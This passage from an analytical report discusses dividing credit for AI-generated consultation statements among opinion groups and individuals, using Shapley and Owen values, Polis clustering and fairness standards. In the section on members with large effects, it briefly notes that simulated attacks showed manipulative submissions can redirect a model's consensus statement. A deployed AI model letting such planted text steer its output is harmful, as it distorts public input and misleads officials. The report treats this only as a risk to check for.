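An analyst who has only written replies could instead build a table like Polis's from the claim-tracing scores described earlier. A language model would score how much each reply supports each main claim. The analyst would need to add a separate score for opposition to the prompt, so that silence doesn't count as disagreement. The model's mistakes would put some people in the wrong group.

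Groups can also be chosen by hand. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* allows for groups based on people's responses to a few selected comments. For example, the groups could be supporters of the bus lane, opponents and people with no view. Participants can easily check which group they belong to, but whoever selects the comments decides which disagreement matters.

### Regenerating statements for whole groups

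In the *group-level game*, each opinion group is one player. Suppose the participants fall into $m$ groups, $G_1, \dots, G_m$, with each person in exactly one. The value of a set of groups $T$ is the score of the statement that the model writes from all of their members' opinions:

$$u(T) = v\Bigl(\bigcup_{k \in T} G_k\Bigr).$$

Each group's Shapley value comes from the usual formula, with $u$ in place of $v$ and $m$ groups in place of $n$ participants. The analyst forms the groups once, from the full data, and keeps them fixed, because clustering again for every coalition would change the players during the calculation.

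Five groups form $2^5 - 1 = 31$ non-empty coalitions. The analyst can regenerate the statement 50 times for each coalition, which makes 1,550 statements. With 300 participants who each wrote 100 tokens, this costs about $51 on Sol. With two groups, the analyst needs only 150 statements, which cost about $6.

The results are also much more precise than individual estimates. Because the calculation covers every coalition, generation noise is the only source of random error. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier Monte Carlo example, each of the five groups' Shapley values has a standard error of about 0.003, assuming another 50 runs of the default text, which cost about ten cents. If the groups share a total of 1, their average value is 0.2, so the error is under 2% of the average. Estimating individual values with an error of 15% of the average required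 6.5 million statements.

Attribution can use narrower groups than the ones Polis reports. Ten groups would form 1,023 coalitions, and running each coalition 50 times would cost about $1,640. Twenty groups would form over a million, so the analyst would have to sample coalitions.

The analyst also must decide how to treat people who voted too little to join a group. If they are left out of every coalition, even the largest coalition differs from the input used to write the published statement. Including them in every coalition treats their ideas as part of the default text. It seems better to make them an extra player, even though they may have little in common. With five opinion groups, the extra player doubles the cost to about $102.

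### How grouping changes the credit

Suppose residents D, E and F all want a pedestrian crossing, and a point enters the statement only if at least two of them back it. Counted as individuals, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, because the second person to join brings the crossing into the statement, and each resident is second in a third of the possible joining orders.

Suppose D and E form one group and F is in another, perhaps because F voted differently on parking. D and E's group can get the crossing into the statement without help, but F's group cannot.

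| Groups present | Is the crossing in the statement? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 |
| F | No | 0 |
| D and E | Yes | 1 |
| D and E, F | Yes | 1 |

D and E's group therefore gets 1 and F gets 0, although F asked for the same thing. F's support was decisive only in coalitions with D alone or E alone, and neither can form when D and E always appear together. If the algorithm had grouped E with F instead, D would have received 0.

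Real systems can use similar majority rules. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) prompts a model to count the opinions for each position and respect the majority's decision, while including everyone's arguments. If the model follows this instruction, a group's measured influence on the decision can depend on whether the group is large enough to form a majority by itself.

Grouping can also increase a small group's credit. Suppose 100 people ask for a bus lane, with 60 in one group, 39 in a second and one in a third. If a coverage score gives the lane one point and individuals are the units, each supporter gets 0.01, so the groups' totals are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. If groups are the units, any one group is enough to earn the point, so each gets 1/3, which is about 33 times the third group's earlier total.

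This happens because the supporters are spread across groups. If the analyst had grouped people by their view of the bus lane, all 100 supporters would be in one group, which would receive the whole point. But people who agree about the lane may disagree about the library, so no single grouping can keep the supporters of every request together.

If each person adds a fixed amount to the score, whoever else is present, then grouping doesn't change the credit, and a group's value is the sum of its members' individual values. This will rarely hold for collective statements, because people repeat each other and build on each other's ideas.

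### Should larger groups get more credit?

Suppose 300 participants fall into groups of 240 and 60, and each group receives half of the credit. Splitting each half equally within its group gives each member of the large group 0.0021 and each member of the small group 0.0083, four times as much. Shapley's symmetry condition can produce this result because, in the group-level game, it applies to groups, whatever their size.

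Three standards of fairness lead to different divisions. The last row of the table uses a minimum share of 0.30 as an illustration.

| Standard | Group of 240 | Group of 60 | Credit per member of the small group, relative to the large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per head | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Equal weight per group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| A minimum share for minorities | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.7 |

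*Equal weight per head* follows from political equality and gives a group of 240 people four times the weight of a group of 60. It also makes group boundaries less important, since splitting a group in two doesn't give its members more weight. But a large majority can take up most of the statement, even on questions where the minority has more at stake.

Changing the value function is not always enough to meet this standard. In the earlier bus-lane example, counting the people whose request appears in the statement gave each individual equal credit. This also works for groups if the 240 want a bus lane and the 60 want longer library hours, because the groups then get 240 and 60 points. But if both groups want the bus lane, either group alone is enough to earn all 300 points, so they get 150 each, or about 0.6 points per member of the large group and 2.5 per member of the small one. The analyst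 can avoid this by estimating individual Shapley values and adding them up within each group, but even 150 orders would cost about $1,440 on Sol.

*Equal weight per group* treats each group as a point of view. It suits an official who already knows from the votes how many people hold each view and now wants to know what the arguments are. It also limits the influence of organised campaigns, since a hundred form letters are likely to fall into the same group.

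Polis uses a similar idea to find common ground. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues define a comment's *group-aware consensus* as the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree with it:

$$C(c) = \prod_{g} P_g(c).$$

Suppose 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one agree with a comment. Overall support is 74%, but the product of the two rates is 0.09. If 65% of each group agrees with another comment, its overall support is lower, at 65%, but its product is higher, at 0.42. Group size doesn't affect the product, and strong opposition from any one group keeps it low.

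The weakness of this standard is that it depends on the number of groups. If both groups want the bus lane, a coverage score gives each half the credit. If the algorithm splits the group of 60 into two groups of 30 who all still want the lane, each of the three groups gets a third. The same 60 people now get two-thirds of the credit, although their opinions haven't changed.

*Protection for minorities* sets a minimum for what a small group receives without requiring equality between groups. One reason for it is that people who are outvoted on every question may have no reason to take part again. Another is that a decision can affect a few people much more than everyone else. Spang and Coeckelbergh argue for considering such unequal stakes in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. For example, five residents whose street would lose its only disabled parking bay might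 deserve more weight than their number suggests, but neither votes nor embeddings would show that they have more at stake.

Organisers can build this protection into the system that writes the statement. Tessler and colleagues note that changing the voting rule used to select among the Habermas Machine's candidate statements could deliberately amplify minority voices. A more exact rule, *justified representation*, comes from research on committee elections. If 300 people contributed to a statement with room for ten points, the rule would require that whenever 30 or more of them share a request, at least one member of that group finds something they asked for in the text. The rule doesn't depend on a clustering algorithm, but it wouldn't protect a group of five.

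The choice between these standards depends on how people will use the scores. Giving each participant equal weight fits a claim that the process treated participants equally. If the claim is instead that the statement covered the main points of view, equal weight for each group is a better fit. Whichever standard is used, publishing each group's size next to its score lets readers work out what the other would imply.

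### Majority and minority weight in the Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* tested how much weight the Habermas Machine gave each side of a disagreement. In the main experiments, participants disagreed with each other about the proposal under discussion at the start of 77% of rounds.

The researchers converted every opinion and group statement into an embedding of 768 numbers. An embedding reflects topic and style as well as stance, so they found the direction that runs from "agree" to "disagree" on each question and measured each text's position along it. These positions correlated at 0.64 with the ratings people gave when asked directly for their stance. The positions of 96% of the group statements fell within the range of their own group's opinions.

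They then modelled each statement's position $s$ as a weighted average of the majority's position and the minority's:

$$s = (1-w)\,x_{\text{majority}} + w\,x_{\text{minority}}.$$

The minority weights from earlier, 0.29 before the critiques and 0.36 (standard error 0.03) after them, are estimates of $w$. The first matches the minority's average share of the group, so the initial statements gave the two sides equal weight per head. The revised statements gave each minority member about 1.4 times the weight of a majority member. A likely explanation, given in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, is that the first statement appealed to the majority and so drew more criticism from the minority.

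Proportional weight still leaves the minority further from the statement than the majority. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at −1, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.42, which is 0.58 from the majority and 1.42 from the minority. With the higher weight of 0.36, the distances are 0.72 and 1.28. An organiser who wants the statement to be equally close to both sides would need to give the minority a weight of 0.5, whatever its size.

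The weights measure representation, not influence. The researchers didn't regenerate the statements without the minority's opinions, so a minority weight of 0.36 is different from a group-level Shapley value of 0.36. A single agree-disagree scale also can't show whether the text included the minority's reasons. Outside judges found no clear difference between the machine's statements and those by human mediators in whether the minority view was included. Although the minority had extra weight in the text, the majority grew more often, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26% for the minority.

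The Habermas Machine groups had about five members. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several language models on 1,000 opinions at a time, using one question about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Participants reported whether they considered their view a minority one. On average, every model's summaries represented these self-reported minority opinions less well than the other opinions. This doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine result, because proportional weight would also leave individual members of a minority less well represented. But organisers of large consultations shouldn't expect the extra minority weight found in small groups, particularly if their system has no round of critiques.

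### How stable are the groups?

Random starting points rarely change the clustering results in Polis. Gelauff ran the clustering on each of 180 conversations with six different starting points for the PCA, and the results were identical in 97.8% of cases.

The order in which votes arrive matters more. Polis updates its groups throughout a conversation and starts each update from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on earlier ones. When Gelauff clustered the final votes from scratch, he got the same number of groups as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. The number of conversations with five groups rose from three to 12. He doesn't claim his groupings are better. He also couldn't reproduce the group membership Polis reported from the exported data, which lacks the intermediate results.

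The export includes each participant's assigned group, so an analyst can calculate scores for the groups that Polis reported, although nobody can independently confirm how the software formed those groups.

Settings also affect the groups. Rejecting a comment removes its votes from the clustering, and changing the seven-vote cutoff changes which participants are included. The software also affects which votes people cast, because it selects the comments they see. Under the intended formula, a comment with ten agree votes gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagree votes, if the two comments separate participants equally well. Gelauff reports that a bug gave all comments an equal chance of being selected between March 2025 and July 2026. The same residents could therefore have seen different comments and formed different groups depending on when their council ran the consultation.

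Small changes in group membership can greatly change how credit is divided. Suppose all 300 participants want a crossing, and it enters the statement if more than half of them are present to ask for it. With groups of 160, 80 and 60, the largest group can bring in the crossing by itself, while the other two have only 140 people between them, so the largest gets all the credit. If 20 people move from the first group to the second, the sizes become 140, 100 and 60. Now no group has a majority alone but any two do, so each gets 1/3 of the credit. Losing an eighth of its members has cut the first group's credit by two-thirds.

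An analyst can check the groups without running a language model. They can delete a random tenth of the votes, cluster the rest, and repeat this 100 times, recording how often each pair of participants ends up in the same group. People who keep changing groups are probably near a boundary between groups, and the published results should identify groups that contain many of them.

A second test is to calculate the credit under several groupings. For two, three, four and five groups, the analyst needs statements from 53 different coalitions, counting the coalition of everyone only once. With 50 runs each, that takes 2,650 statements and costs about $86 on Sol. The analyst can then compare the credit that the same people's groups receive under each grouping. If it varies by much more than the standard error of 0.003, generating more statements won't resolve the uncertainty, because it comes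 from the choice of groups.

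## How far can group credit be divided among individuals?

Once an analyst has a score for each opinion group, they can get individual scores without regenerating any more statements by giving every member an equal share. The shares are accurate if the members contributed about equally and the group's score is close to the total they would have earned as individuals.

### Cluster Shapley

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Document Valuation in LLM Summaries*, built a method called Cluster Shapley on equal division. It has three steps:

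1. Convert each text to an embedding, and group texts so that every pair in a group is within a set distance of each other.
2. Join each group's texts into one long text and calculate the groups' Shapley values in the group-level game.
3. Divide each group's value equally among its texts.

The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so texts with nearly the same meaning have a distance close to 0. Standard clustering software can form chains, in which A is close to B and B is close to C but A and C are far apart. To prevent this, Ye and Yoganarasimhan's algorithm repeatedly shrinks the linking radius by 5% and reclusters until every pair in every group is within the limit.

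Let $\phi_i$ be person $i$'s exact Shapley value when individuals are the players, $\tilde\phi_i$ the share that the method gives them, and $|G|$ the size of their group. Ye and Yoganarasimhan prove that

$$|\tilde\phi_i - \phi_i| \le b_i + \frac{\delta}{|G|}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the *grouping error*, the gap between the person's exact value and an equal share of their group's exact value. The other term comes from sampling, where $\delta$ is the largest error in any group's estimated value. It is zero if the analyst scores every combination of groups without noise. Generating more statements reduces $\delta$ but does not change $b_i$.

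Equal shares can therefore look much more accurate than they are. For example, each of the five groups' values has a standard error of about 0.003, which becomes only 0.00005 per person when divided among 60 members. But this figure leaves out the grouping error, which may be hundreds of times larger.

Grouping error has two sources. Members may have contributed different amounts, and the group's value may differ from the sum of its members' individual values. If texts that are close together make similar contributions, then

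$$b_i \le L d + \frac{\Gamma}{|G|},$$

where $d$ is the distance limit, $L$ is the most that two texts' contributions can differ per unit of distance, and $\Gamma$ is the gap between the group's value and the sum of its members' values. In their experiment on product reviews, which scored summaries from 0 to 10, Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that $L = 2.5$ held in more than 95% of comparisons between similar reviews. With a distance limit of 0.2, that still allows two reviews' contributions to differ by 0.5 points, about half of what an average review was worth.

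The second source of error can affect people who wrote exactly the same thing. In the pedestrian-crossing example, D and E have identical opinions, and their group gets a credit of 1. Equal division gives each of them 1/2, which is 1/6 more than their individual value.

### The test on product reviews

Ye and Yoganarasimhan wrote two questions about each of 24 Amazon products. For each of the 48 questions, they retrieved the eight most relevant reviews and had GPT-4o write a summary from every non-empty subset of them, 255 in all. GPT-4o then scored each summary four times for how much useful information it covered, and the researchers averaged the scores. Calculating exact Shapley values this way cost about $1.30 per question.

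For a question about the controller's quality, the values ranged from 0.17 for a review that mostly praised the fast shipping to 1.83 for one that compared the product with a faulty one from eBay. A distance limit of 0.05 produced six groups, which reduced the number of subsets from 255 to 63. Two reviews that praised the low price shared a group. Their exact values were 0.59 and 0.53, and Cluster Shapley gave each 0.58. The average error across the eight reviews was 0.04.

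The table shows results averaged over all 48 questions. *Equal shares* means dividing the full summary's score by eight. *Relevance weights* divide it in proportion to how similar each review's embedding is to the question's. The formula for percentage errors adds 0.1 to each exact value so that values near zero don't inflate the errors too much.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error | Share of the 255 subsets scored |
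|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 158% | less than 0.01 |
| Relevance weights | 0.34 | 32% | less than 0.01 |
| Cluster Shapley, limit 0.70 | 0.23 | 26% | 0.02 |
| Cluster Shapley, limit 0.50 | 0.19 | 21% | 0.18 |
| Cluster Shapley, limit 0.20 | 0.09 | 12% | 0.60 |
| Cluster Shapley, limit 0.01 | 0.04 | 7% | 0.77 |

An average review was worth 1.08 points, so equal shares were off by about 30% of that. Relevance weights had no smaller an absolute error. Their percentage error was much lower, probably because of reviews worth almost nothing, where even slightly too much credit is a large percentage error.

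Cluster Shapley needed only 20 to 40 subsets to reach an error of 0.20, while random orders (Monte Carlo), truncated Monte Carlo and Kernel SHAP each needed at least 110. With the fewest subsets, these three methods had errors above 0.4, so dividing the score equally would have been more accurate. Cluster Shapley's advantage disappeared at about 150 subsets. It uses about that many with a distance limit of 0.20, so the other methods could match its 0.09 error with the same number of subsets.

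These errors also leave out generation noise, because the researchers kept one summary for each subset, with its average score, and used these stored results for every method. Naudot and colleagues store outputs in a similar way and show that the Shapley conditions then hold exactly, but the values still depend on which outputs the model happened to produce. In a side test with five questions and five reviews each, Ye and Yoganarasimhan attributed 53% of the variance in scores to writing the summary and 47% to scoring it. Even when four scores were averaged, the Shapley values in that test had a variance of about 0.05, or a standard deviation of 0.22. This standard deviation is larger than most of the Cluster Shapley errors in the table, so errors as small as 0.04 mainly show how well the method reproduces one set of noisy results.

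Changing the model that wrote the summaries also affected how much credit reviews received. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced GPT-4o and the same judge scored both sets of summaries, a review's value changed by an average of 0.28 for the median question. Changing the judge had less effect on the pattern of credit. Shapley values based on Claude's scores correlated at 0.915 with those based on GPT-4o's.

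### From eight reviews to 300 residents

The groups in this experiment were very small. With a limit of 0.20, Cluster Shapley scored an average of about 153 subsets per question. Seven groups form 127 subsets and eight form 255, so most groups probably contained a single review. An opinion group in a consultation may contain dozens of people who voted alike on the main proposals but made quite different suggestions.

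Suppose a group of 60 has a credit of 0.30. One member's proposal for a night bus for hospital staff accounts for 0.12, and the other 59 members contributed about 0.003 each. Dividing the credit equally gives everyone 0.005. The member who proposed the night bus then gets 1/24 of what she contributed, and each of the others gets about 0.002 too much. Measuring the group's credit more precisely wouldn't reveal this problem, because the total is already exactly right.

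Grouping by text with a strict distance limit could separate her from the others if most of her reply was about the night bus. But if she mentioned it in only one sentence and otherwise repeated her neighbours' requests, her reply's embedding might be almost the same as theirs. Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduced this problem by having a language model extract the part of each review relevant to the question before embedding it. An analyst could do the same for each topic in a consultation, but people would then belong to different groups on different topics, and each topic would need its own Shapley calculation.

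When Ye and Yoganarasimhan used standard clustering without the distance limit, their method did worse than truncated Monte Carlo and Kernel SHAP once it scored more than 60 subsets. The k-means algorithm in Polis also has no distance limit.

But strict limits produce many groups. If 300 residents form 100 groups of three, exact calculation is impossible again and the analyst has to sample random orders of the groups. Each order takes 100 statements instead of 300, and dividing a group's credit by three also divides its noise by three. Based on the earlier noise figures, and assuming that a group's contribution varies three times as much as an individual's, the analyst needs about 3,800 orders for a standard error of 0.0005 per person. Those orders require 380,000 statements and cost about $12,300 on Sol, while individual estimates require 6.5 million statements and cost $208,000. In return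 for the saving, the analyst has to accept whatever grouping error remains.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan did test sampling on 30 reviews, but with artificial scores. They gave each review a value in advance and scored each subset as the sum of its reviews' values plus random noise. In such a game, a group is always worth exactly the sum of its members, so the second source of grouping error can't occur. The test shows that the method can handle 30 texts, but not what happens when residents repeat or build on each other's ideas.

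They also describe a variant that avoids this source of error. The analyst picks the most central text in each group, estimates its Shapley value with individuals as the players, and gives every member of the group that value. With five groups, reaching a standard error of 0.0005 would take about 216,000 statements and cost $6,900 on Sol. The variant was no better than the main method in the review experiment, and it wouldn't help the night-bus proposer unless her text was the most central in her group.

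Dividing the credit *unequally* may be a better use of a small budget. The claim-tracing scores described earlier are more useful for this than the relevance weights in the table, which would reward replies for staying close to the consultation question rather than for contributing to the statement. If the statement mentions the night bus and only one member of the group supports that claim, she gets all the group's support credit for it. The analyst can then scale the members' scores so that they add up to the group's measured credit. Regeneration determines how much the group gets, but the division within the group still measures support rather than cause.

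### The Owen value

A more principled way to divide a group's credit is the *Owen value*, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines it as a Shapley value that counts only the orders in which each group's members appear consecutively. This is equivalent to putting the groups in random order, then putting the members within each group in random order.

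Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give the formula. With $m$ groups, for a person $i$ in group $G_k$, it is

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_{T} \sum_{S \subseteq G_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|S|!\,(|G_k|-|S|-1)!}{|G_k|!}\,\bigl[v(Q_T \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_T \cup S)\bigr].$$

$T$ runs over all sets of other groups, and $Q_T$ contains everyone in the groups in $T$. The first fraction is the chance that exactly the groups in $T$ arrive before $G_k$. The second is the chance that exactly the members in $S$ arrive before $i$. Within each group, the Owen values add up to the group's Shapley value, so they divide the same total credit as equal division does.

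For the pedestrian crossing, D and E are in one group and F is alone, so four orders of arrival are permitted. In each, whoever arrives second brings the crossing into the statement.

| Order of arrival | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|
| D, E, F | E |
| E, D, F | D |
| F, D, E | D |
| F, E, D | E |

D and E get 1/2 each and F gets 0, because F makes a difference only when it arrives between D and E, which doesn't happen in any of these orders. The Owen value therefore doesn't undo the effect of grouping on F. Here it gives the same result as equal division because D and E are interchangeable.

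The two rules differ when members contribute different things. If only one member suggests the night bus, and her joining adds 0.12 to the score regardless of who joined before her, her Owen value is 0.12. The other 59 members divide the remaining 0.18 according to what each adds.

Under the Owen value, a person's credit also depends on which group they are in. When the 100 bus-lane supporters were split into groups of 60, 39 and one, a coverage score gave each group 1/3. The lone supporter's Owen value is therefore 0.33, while each person in the group of 60 gets about 0.0056. The Owen value with this kind of score is unsuitable for an organiser who wants equal weight per head.

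### What the Owen value costs

To estimate Owen values by sampling, the analyst draws an order of the groups and an order of the members within each group, then adds people one at a time. With 300 participants, each full ordering of participants requires 300 statements, the same as for ordinary Shapley values. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) develops sampling methods for Owen values in machine-learning models, but in a consultation each new coalition would still need its own statement.

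An analyst who only wants to divide one group's credit can skip part of this work. For a group of 60, each order takes 61 statements, one just before the group arrives and one after each member joins. With the earlier noise figures, 54 orders give each member's Owen value a standard error of about 0.01. The 3,300 statements cost about $105. That error is small enough to find the person whose proposal is worth 0.12, but too large to distinguish the other members from one another. Reducing it to 0.0005 would take 400 times as many statements.

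Exact calculation is easier than for Shapley values because it needs only coalitions that split at most one group. *ShapBPT* (2026), a method for explaining how image-recognition models reach their results, uses a similar restriction. For 30 people in five groups of six, this reduces the number of coalitions from about 1.07 billion to 4,991. Scoring each one ten times would cost about $250 and give each person's value a standard error of 0.002, or 6% of the average share. However, 300 people in five groups of 60 would still require about $10^{20}$ coalitions.

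Repeatedly dividing the groups into smaller ones removes many more coalitions. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) uses such a hierarchy for images, dividing regions into parts until it reaches single pixels. An analyst could split 256 participants in half, split each half again, and continue down to individuals. Only 43,691 non-empty coalitions would remain, and generating one statement for each would cost about $1,200 on Sol.

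One statement per coalition is not enough to estimate each person's value precisely. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, each value would have a standard error of 0.0044, which is more than the average share of 0.0039. Reducing the standard error to 0.0005 would take about 78 runs of every coalition, or 3.4 million statements, and cost about $94,000. Ordinary Shapley sampling would take about 5.5 million statements for the same number of people, so most of the saving disappears when the analyst needs precise individual values.

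The choice of hierarchy also affects the results. Neighbouring pixels in an image often belong to the same object, so it makes sense to group them. Residents have no comparable natural order, so two equally reasonable groupings could give the same person different credit.

### Evidence from real consultations

No published study appears to have estimated Shapley or Owen values for hundreds of consultation participants by regenerating an AI-written statement, or to have checked equal division against such values at that scale. Ye and Yoganarasimhan calculated exact values for at most ten reviews, and did so for only two questions. Patel and colleagues used six sources per question, and Bakker and colleagues ran their exclusion test on groups of five.

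Larger studies of consultations measure representation instead. Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation* examined two topics from Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy, with 5,253 records from 2,861 participants. The method compares the meaning of each submission with the sentences of the official summaries. On average, the summaries covered submissions better than random text of the same length, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. Coverage was lowest for certain opinions, especially criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight. An organiser could use this method to find views that a summary missed, but a well-covered submission may have had no effect on the summary.

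*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* uses 3,000 opinions on ten questions and summaries by 18 language models. The researchers collected 4,500 ratings of summaries from the point of view of individual participants and used them to train a smaller model to make the same judgements. Such a model could predict, for each of hundreds of people, how well they would feel a statement represents them. It could also supply the value function for a Shapley calculation, but someone would still have to generate the statements for it to score.

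Two other projects trace content through a process without dividing credit for the result. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) checks whether a summary of a debate includes each speaker's points and attributes them to the right person. The check relies on extracting what the summary attributes to each speaker, which isn't possible for a collective statement that names nobody. *An AI powered framework for analyzing collective idea evolution in deliberative assemblies*, by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, follows ideas as an assembly turns them into recommendations or drops them. This method could help show when the night bus entered the discussion, but an idea's history doesn't determine how to divide credit among the people who suggested, supported and changed it.

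Researchers could test the division rules at full scale without calculating all 300 values precisely. They could take 300 real opinions and add a distinctive proposal to one, so that they know which participant supplied it. Generating 50 statements with the proposal and 50 without it would cost about $6 on Sol and measure how much the proposal changes the score. They could then compare this change with the extra credit that participant receives under equal division, claim-based weights and sampled Owen values. Repeating the test with the same proposal in several people's opinions would show how each method credits a repeated proposal.

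## What do individuals lose when only groups receive credit?

The rules for dividing a group's credit are still untested at full scale, so a careful organiser might publish only the groups' scores or tell participants only their equal share. Either choice leaves out several things a participant or an official may need to know.

### A share for people whose replies were ignored

Suppose a software fault drops 20 of a group's 60 replies before they reach the model. The other 40 members made the same requests, so a coverage score gives the group 0.30, the same credit as without the fault. Dividing this equally gives each of the 60 members 0.005, including the 20 whose replies never reached the model.

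When individuals are the players, the null-player condition ensures that anyone who adds nothing gets zero credit. In the group-level game, the condition applies only to whole groups, so a member who adds nothing gets as much credit as everyone else in the group.

Some people may be more likely than others to be ignored. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) argues from linguistics that institutions develop their own ways of writing, and that replies from people who don't know these conventions may not count. A model might likewise overlook a reply in which someone describes missing a hospital appointment but doesn't ask for a bus. Equal shares would hide this, because the people affected would have the same scores as their more fluent neighbours. Sharoff also thinks that language models could help by turning personal stories into arguments that institutions recognise, so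 a model might make the problem better or worse.

One defence of group credit is that individual scores would often fail to reveal the fault too. A resident who repeats her neighbours' request has a leave-one-out influence of zero whether or not the model received her reply. Her Shapley value would be slightly above zero if it did, but distinguishing so small a value from zero takes a great many statements. A log of which replies reached the model would show whether hers did better than either score. This defence holds for the 20 people in the example, whose requests entered the statement through others, but not for someone whose lost reply made a point that nobody else made. Her share of 0.005 is false reassurance, and the statement has lost her point.

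### Dissenters and people without a group

Members of an opinion group agree on most votes, but rarely on all of them. Suppose a statement's endorsement score is the sum of everyone's individual effects. In a group of 60, 48 members raise the score by 0.0075 each, while 12 who oppose the group's main proposal lower it by 0.005 each. The group's credit is 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.30. Dividing this equally gives each member +0.005, so the 12 dissenters get credit for raising a score that they lowered.

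Other people hold views that don't fit any of the groups. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) describes a 2012 consultation in which this happened without an algorithm. Central government had cut the funding for council tax relief, and Haringey proposed to pass the cut on to claimants of working age, who would lose about a fifth of their relief. In a questionnaire, the council asked whether all of them should bear the cut equally. Of the people who completed it, 43% agreed and 44% disagreed. About 20 of the 1,287 responses made a different point, that the council could cover the shortfall by raising council tax or cutting services. When the anti-poverty campaigner Paul Nicolson emailed to oppose the whole proposal, the council replied that it was unclear which group he wanted to protect.

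Clustering people by their answers to that question would have produced one group in favour of equal cuts and one against. It would have split the 20 between the two groups, leaving out any who, like Nicolson, wrote in without voting. Yet their point decided the case. The court held the consultation unlawful because the council hadn't mentioned the alternatives or explained why it rejected them, and Lord Wilson called Nicolson's protest "well-directed".

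Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that Polis separates public opinion from the individuals who are supposed to have produced it, because the software groups people by voting patterns alone. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. His association stopped using Polis after one trial because it saw no substantive connection between the statements that the software presented as consensus. If the organisers can't say what a group believes, its members learn little from a group credit of 0.30. However, Connor draws mainly on the developers' talks and papers, and she found no other public criticism like his, so it isn't clear how common his experience is.

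Polis's developers have a good answer to part of this. In a 2022 interview that Connor analyses, co-founder Colin Megill pointed out that most social media users read but never write, whereas voting takes almost no effort. Grouping by votes therefore includes people whom a method based on written replies would miss. Polis would also have let Nicolson submit his point for others to vote on, which a fixed questionnaire doesn't allow. The dissenters' votes stay in the data too, where a researcher can find them. But an official who reads only the credit scores won't see them, and 20 people among 1,287 are unlikely to form their own group.

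### One member with a large effect

Equal shares also hide members who contributed far more than their neighbours, such as the resident who proposed the night bus for hospital staff. This may concern other people even if she doesn't mind, because a large hidden effect can be a sign of manipulation. Simulated attacks in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* suggest that a submission written to manipulate the model can redirect a consensus statement.

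One participant's large influence on a statement can also matter when nobody has broken any rules. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes an English pilot in which AI helps planners analyse what developers, residents and community groups say about local development plans. Suppose a developer and 59 people looking for a first home all support building on a field, and the developer's reply supplies nearly everything the statement says about access roads. Readers see only a score of 0.30 for the group of 60 housing supporters. They might treat the passage on roads more cautiously if they knew it came mostly from a company with a financial interest.

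Still, an unusually large effect is often a good thing. If one resident has the only workable idea for a dangerous junction, a useful statement will include it. An organiser can find such effects with a modest Monte Carlo sample, without scoring everyone precisely. The developer example is therefore a stronger reason to check for unusual influence than to publish 300 individual scores. Group credit can't replace that check, because a group's total can be the same whether one member or all 60 produced it.

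### Nobody to speak for the group

Unlike members of a tenants' association, the members of an opinion group didn't choose to join it. They may never have met, and they have no elected committee to speak for them, which a tenants' association usually has. If the group's credit looks too low, it's unclear who may complain or who could accept a correction for everyone.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes rules for challenging an AI-written statement and illustrates them with an imaginary consultation on transport. An algorithm puts 12 of the 200 participants in a group that wants better access for disabled people. One member complains that a clause on "inclusive design" leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which this member calls "the core of our argument", and then chooses a new wording from three that the system offers. The other 11 can file their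 own challenges or vote against the finished statement, but nobody asks them whether the first member speaks for the group. They would also struggle to force a change together, because Zaghouani suggests a threshold of 20% of active participants to trigger a reconsideration, which means 40 people if all 200 are active.

One answer is that a person can complain without a spokesperson. Under Zaghouani's rules, any participant can flag a clause that misrepresents their own contribution, whatever group they are in. The courts didn't require a spokesperson in the Haringey case either. When the woman bringing the appeal became too ill to continue, the Supreme Court, with both sides' consent, let Ms Moseley, another resident who had lost part of her relief, take her place. She hadn't been one of the original claimants and needed no mandate from the 36,000 households entitled to the benefit.

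Participants can more easily support complaints about the text than complaints about credit, because anyone can read the text. A participant with only a group score can't show that her own reply received too little weight, because nobody measured its weight.

### Reasons to accept group credit

Most people would learn very little from their individual scores. Suppose one of 300 residents learns that her score is 0.0031 and her neighbour's is 0.0036. In the earlier noise example, the standard error would be as large as that difference even after 6.5 million statements. Publishing the two figures would suggest precision they don't have, and she could do nothing useful with them anyway. Voters similarly expect officials to count their ballots, but not to calculate how much each ballot mattered.

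Individual scores can also expose people. Suppose a council publishes influence scores by participant number, and participant 47 gets all the credit for the loading bays. Only the baker mentioned delivery vans, so anyone who has talked to him about the consultation can guess that he is number 47. If the council has also released each participant's votes, his customers can look up how he voted on every other proposal. Zaghouani warns that detailed attribution may discourage people from being candid, particularly on sensitive subjects. Group credit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. People may be able to identify the members of a group of five, and Zaghouani notes that someone could reuse the clusters for surveillance of people's opinions.

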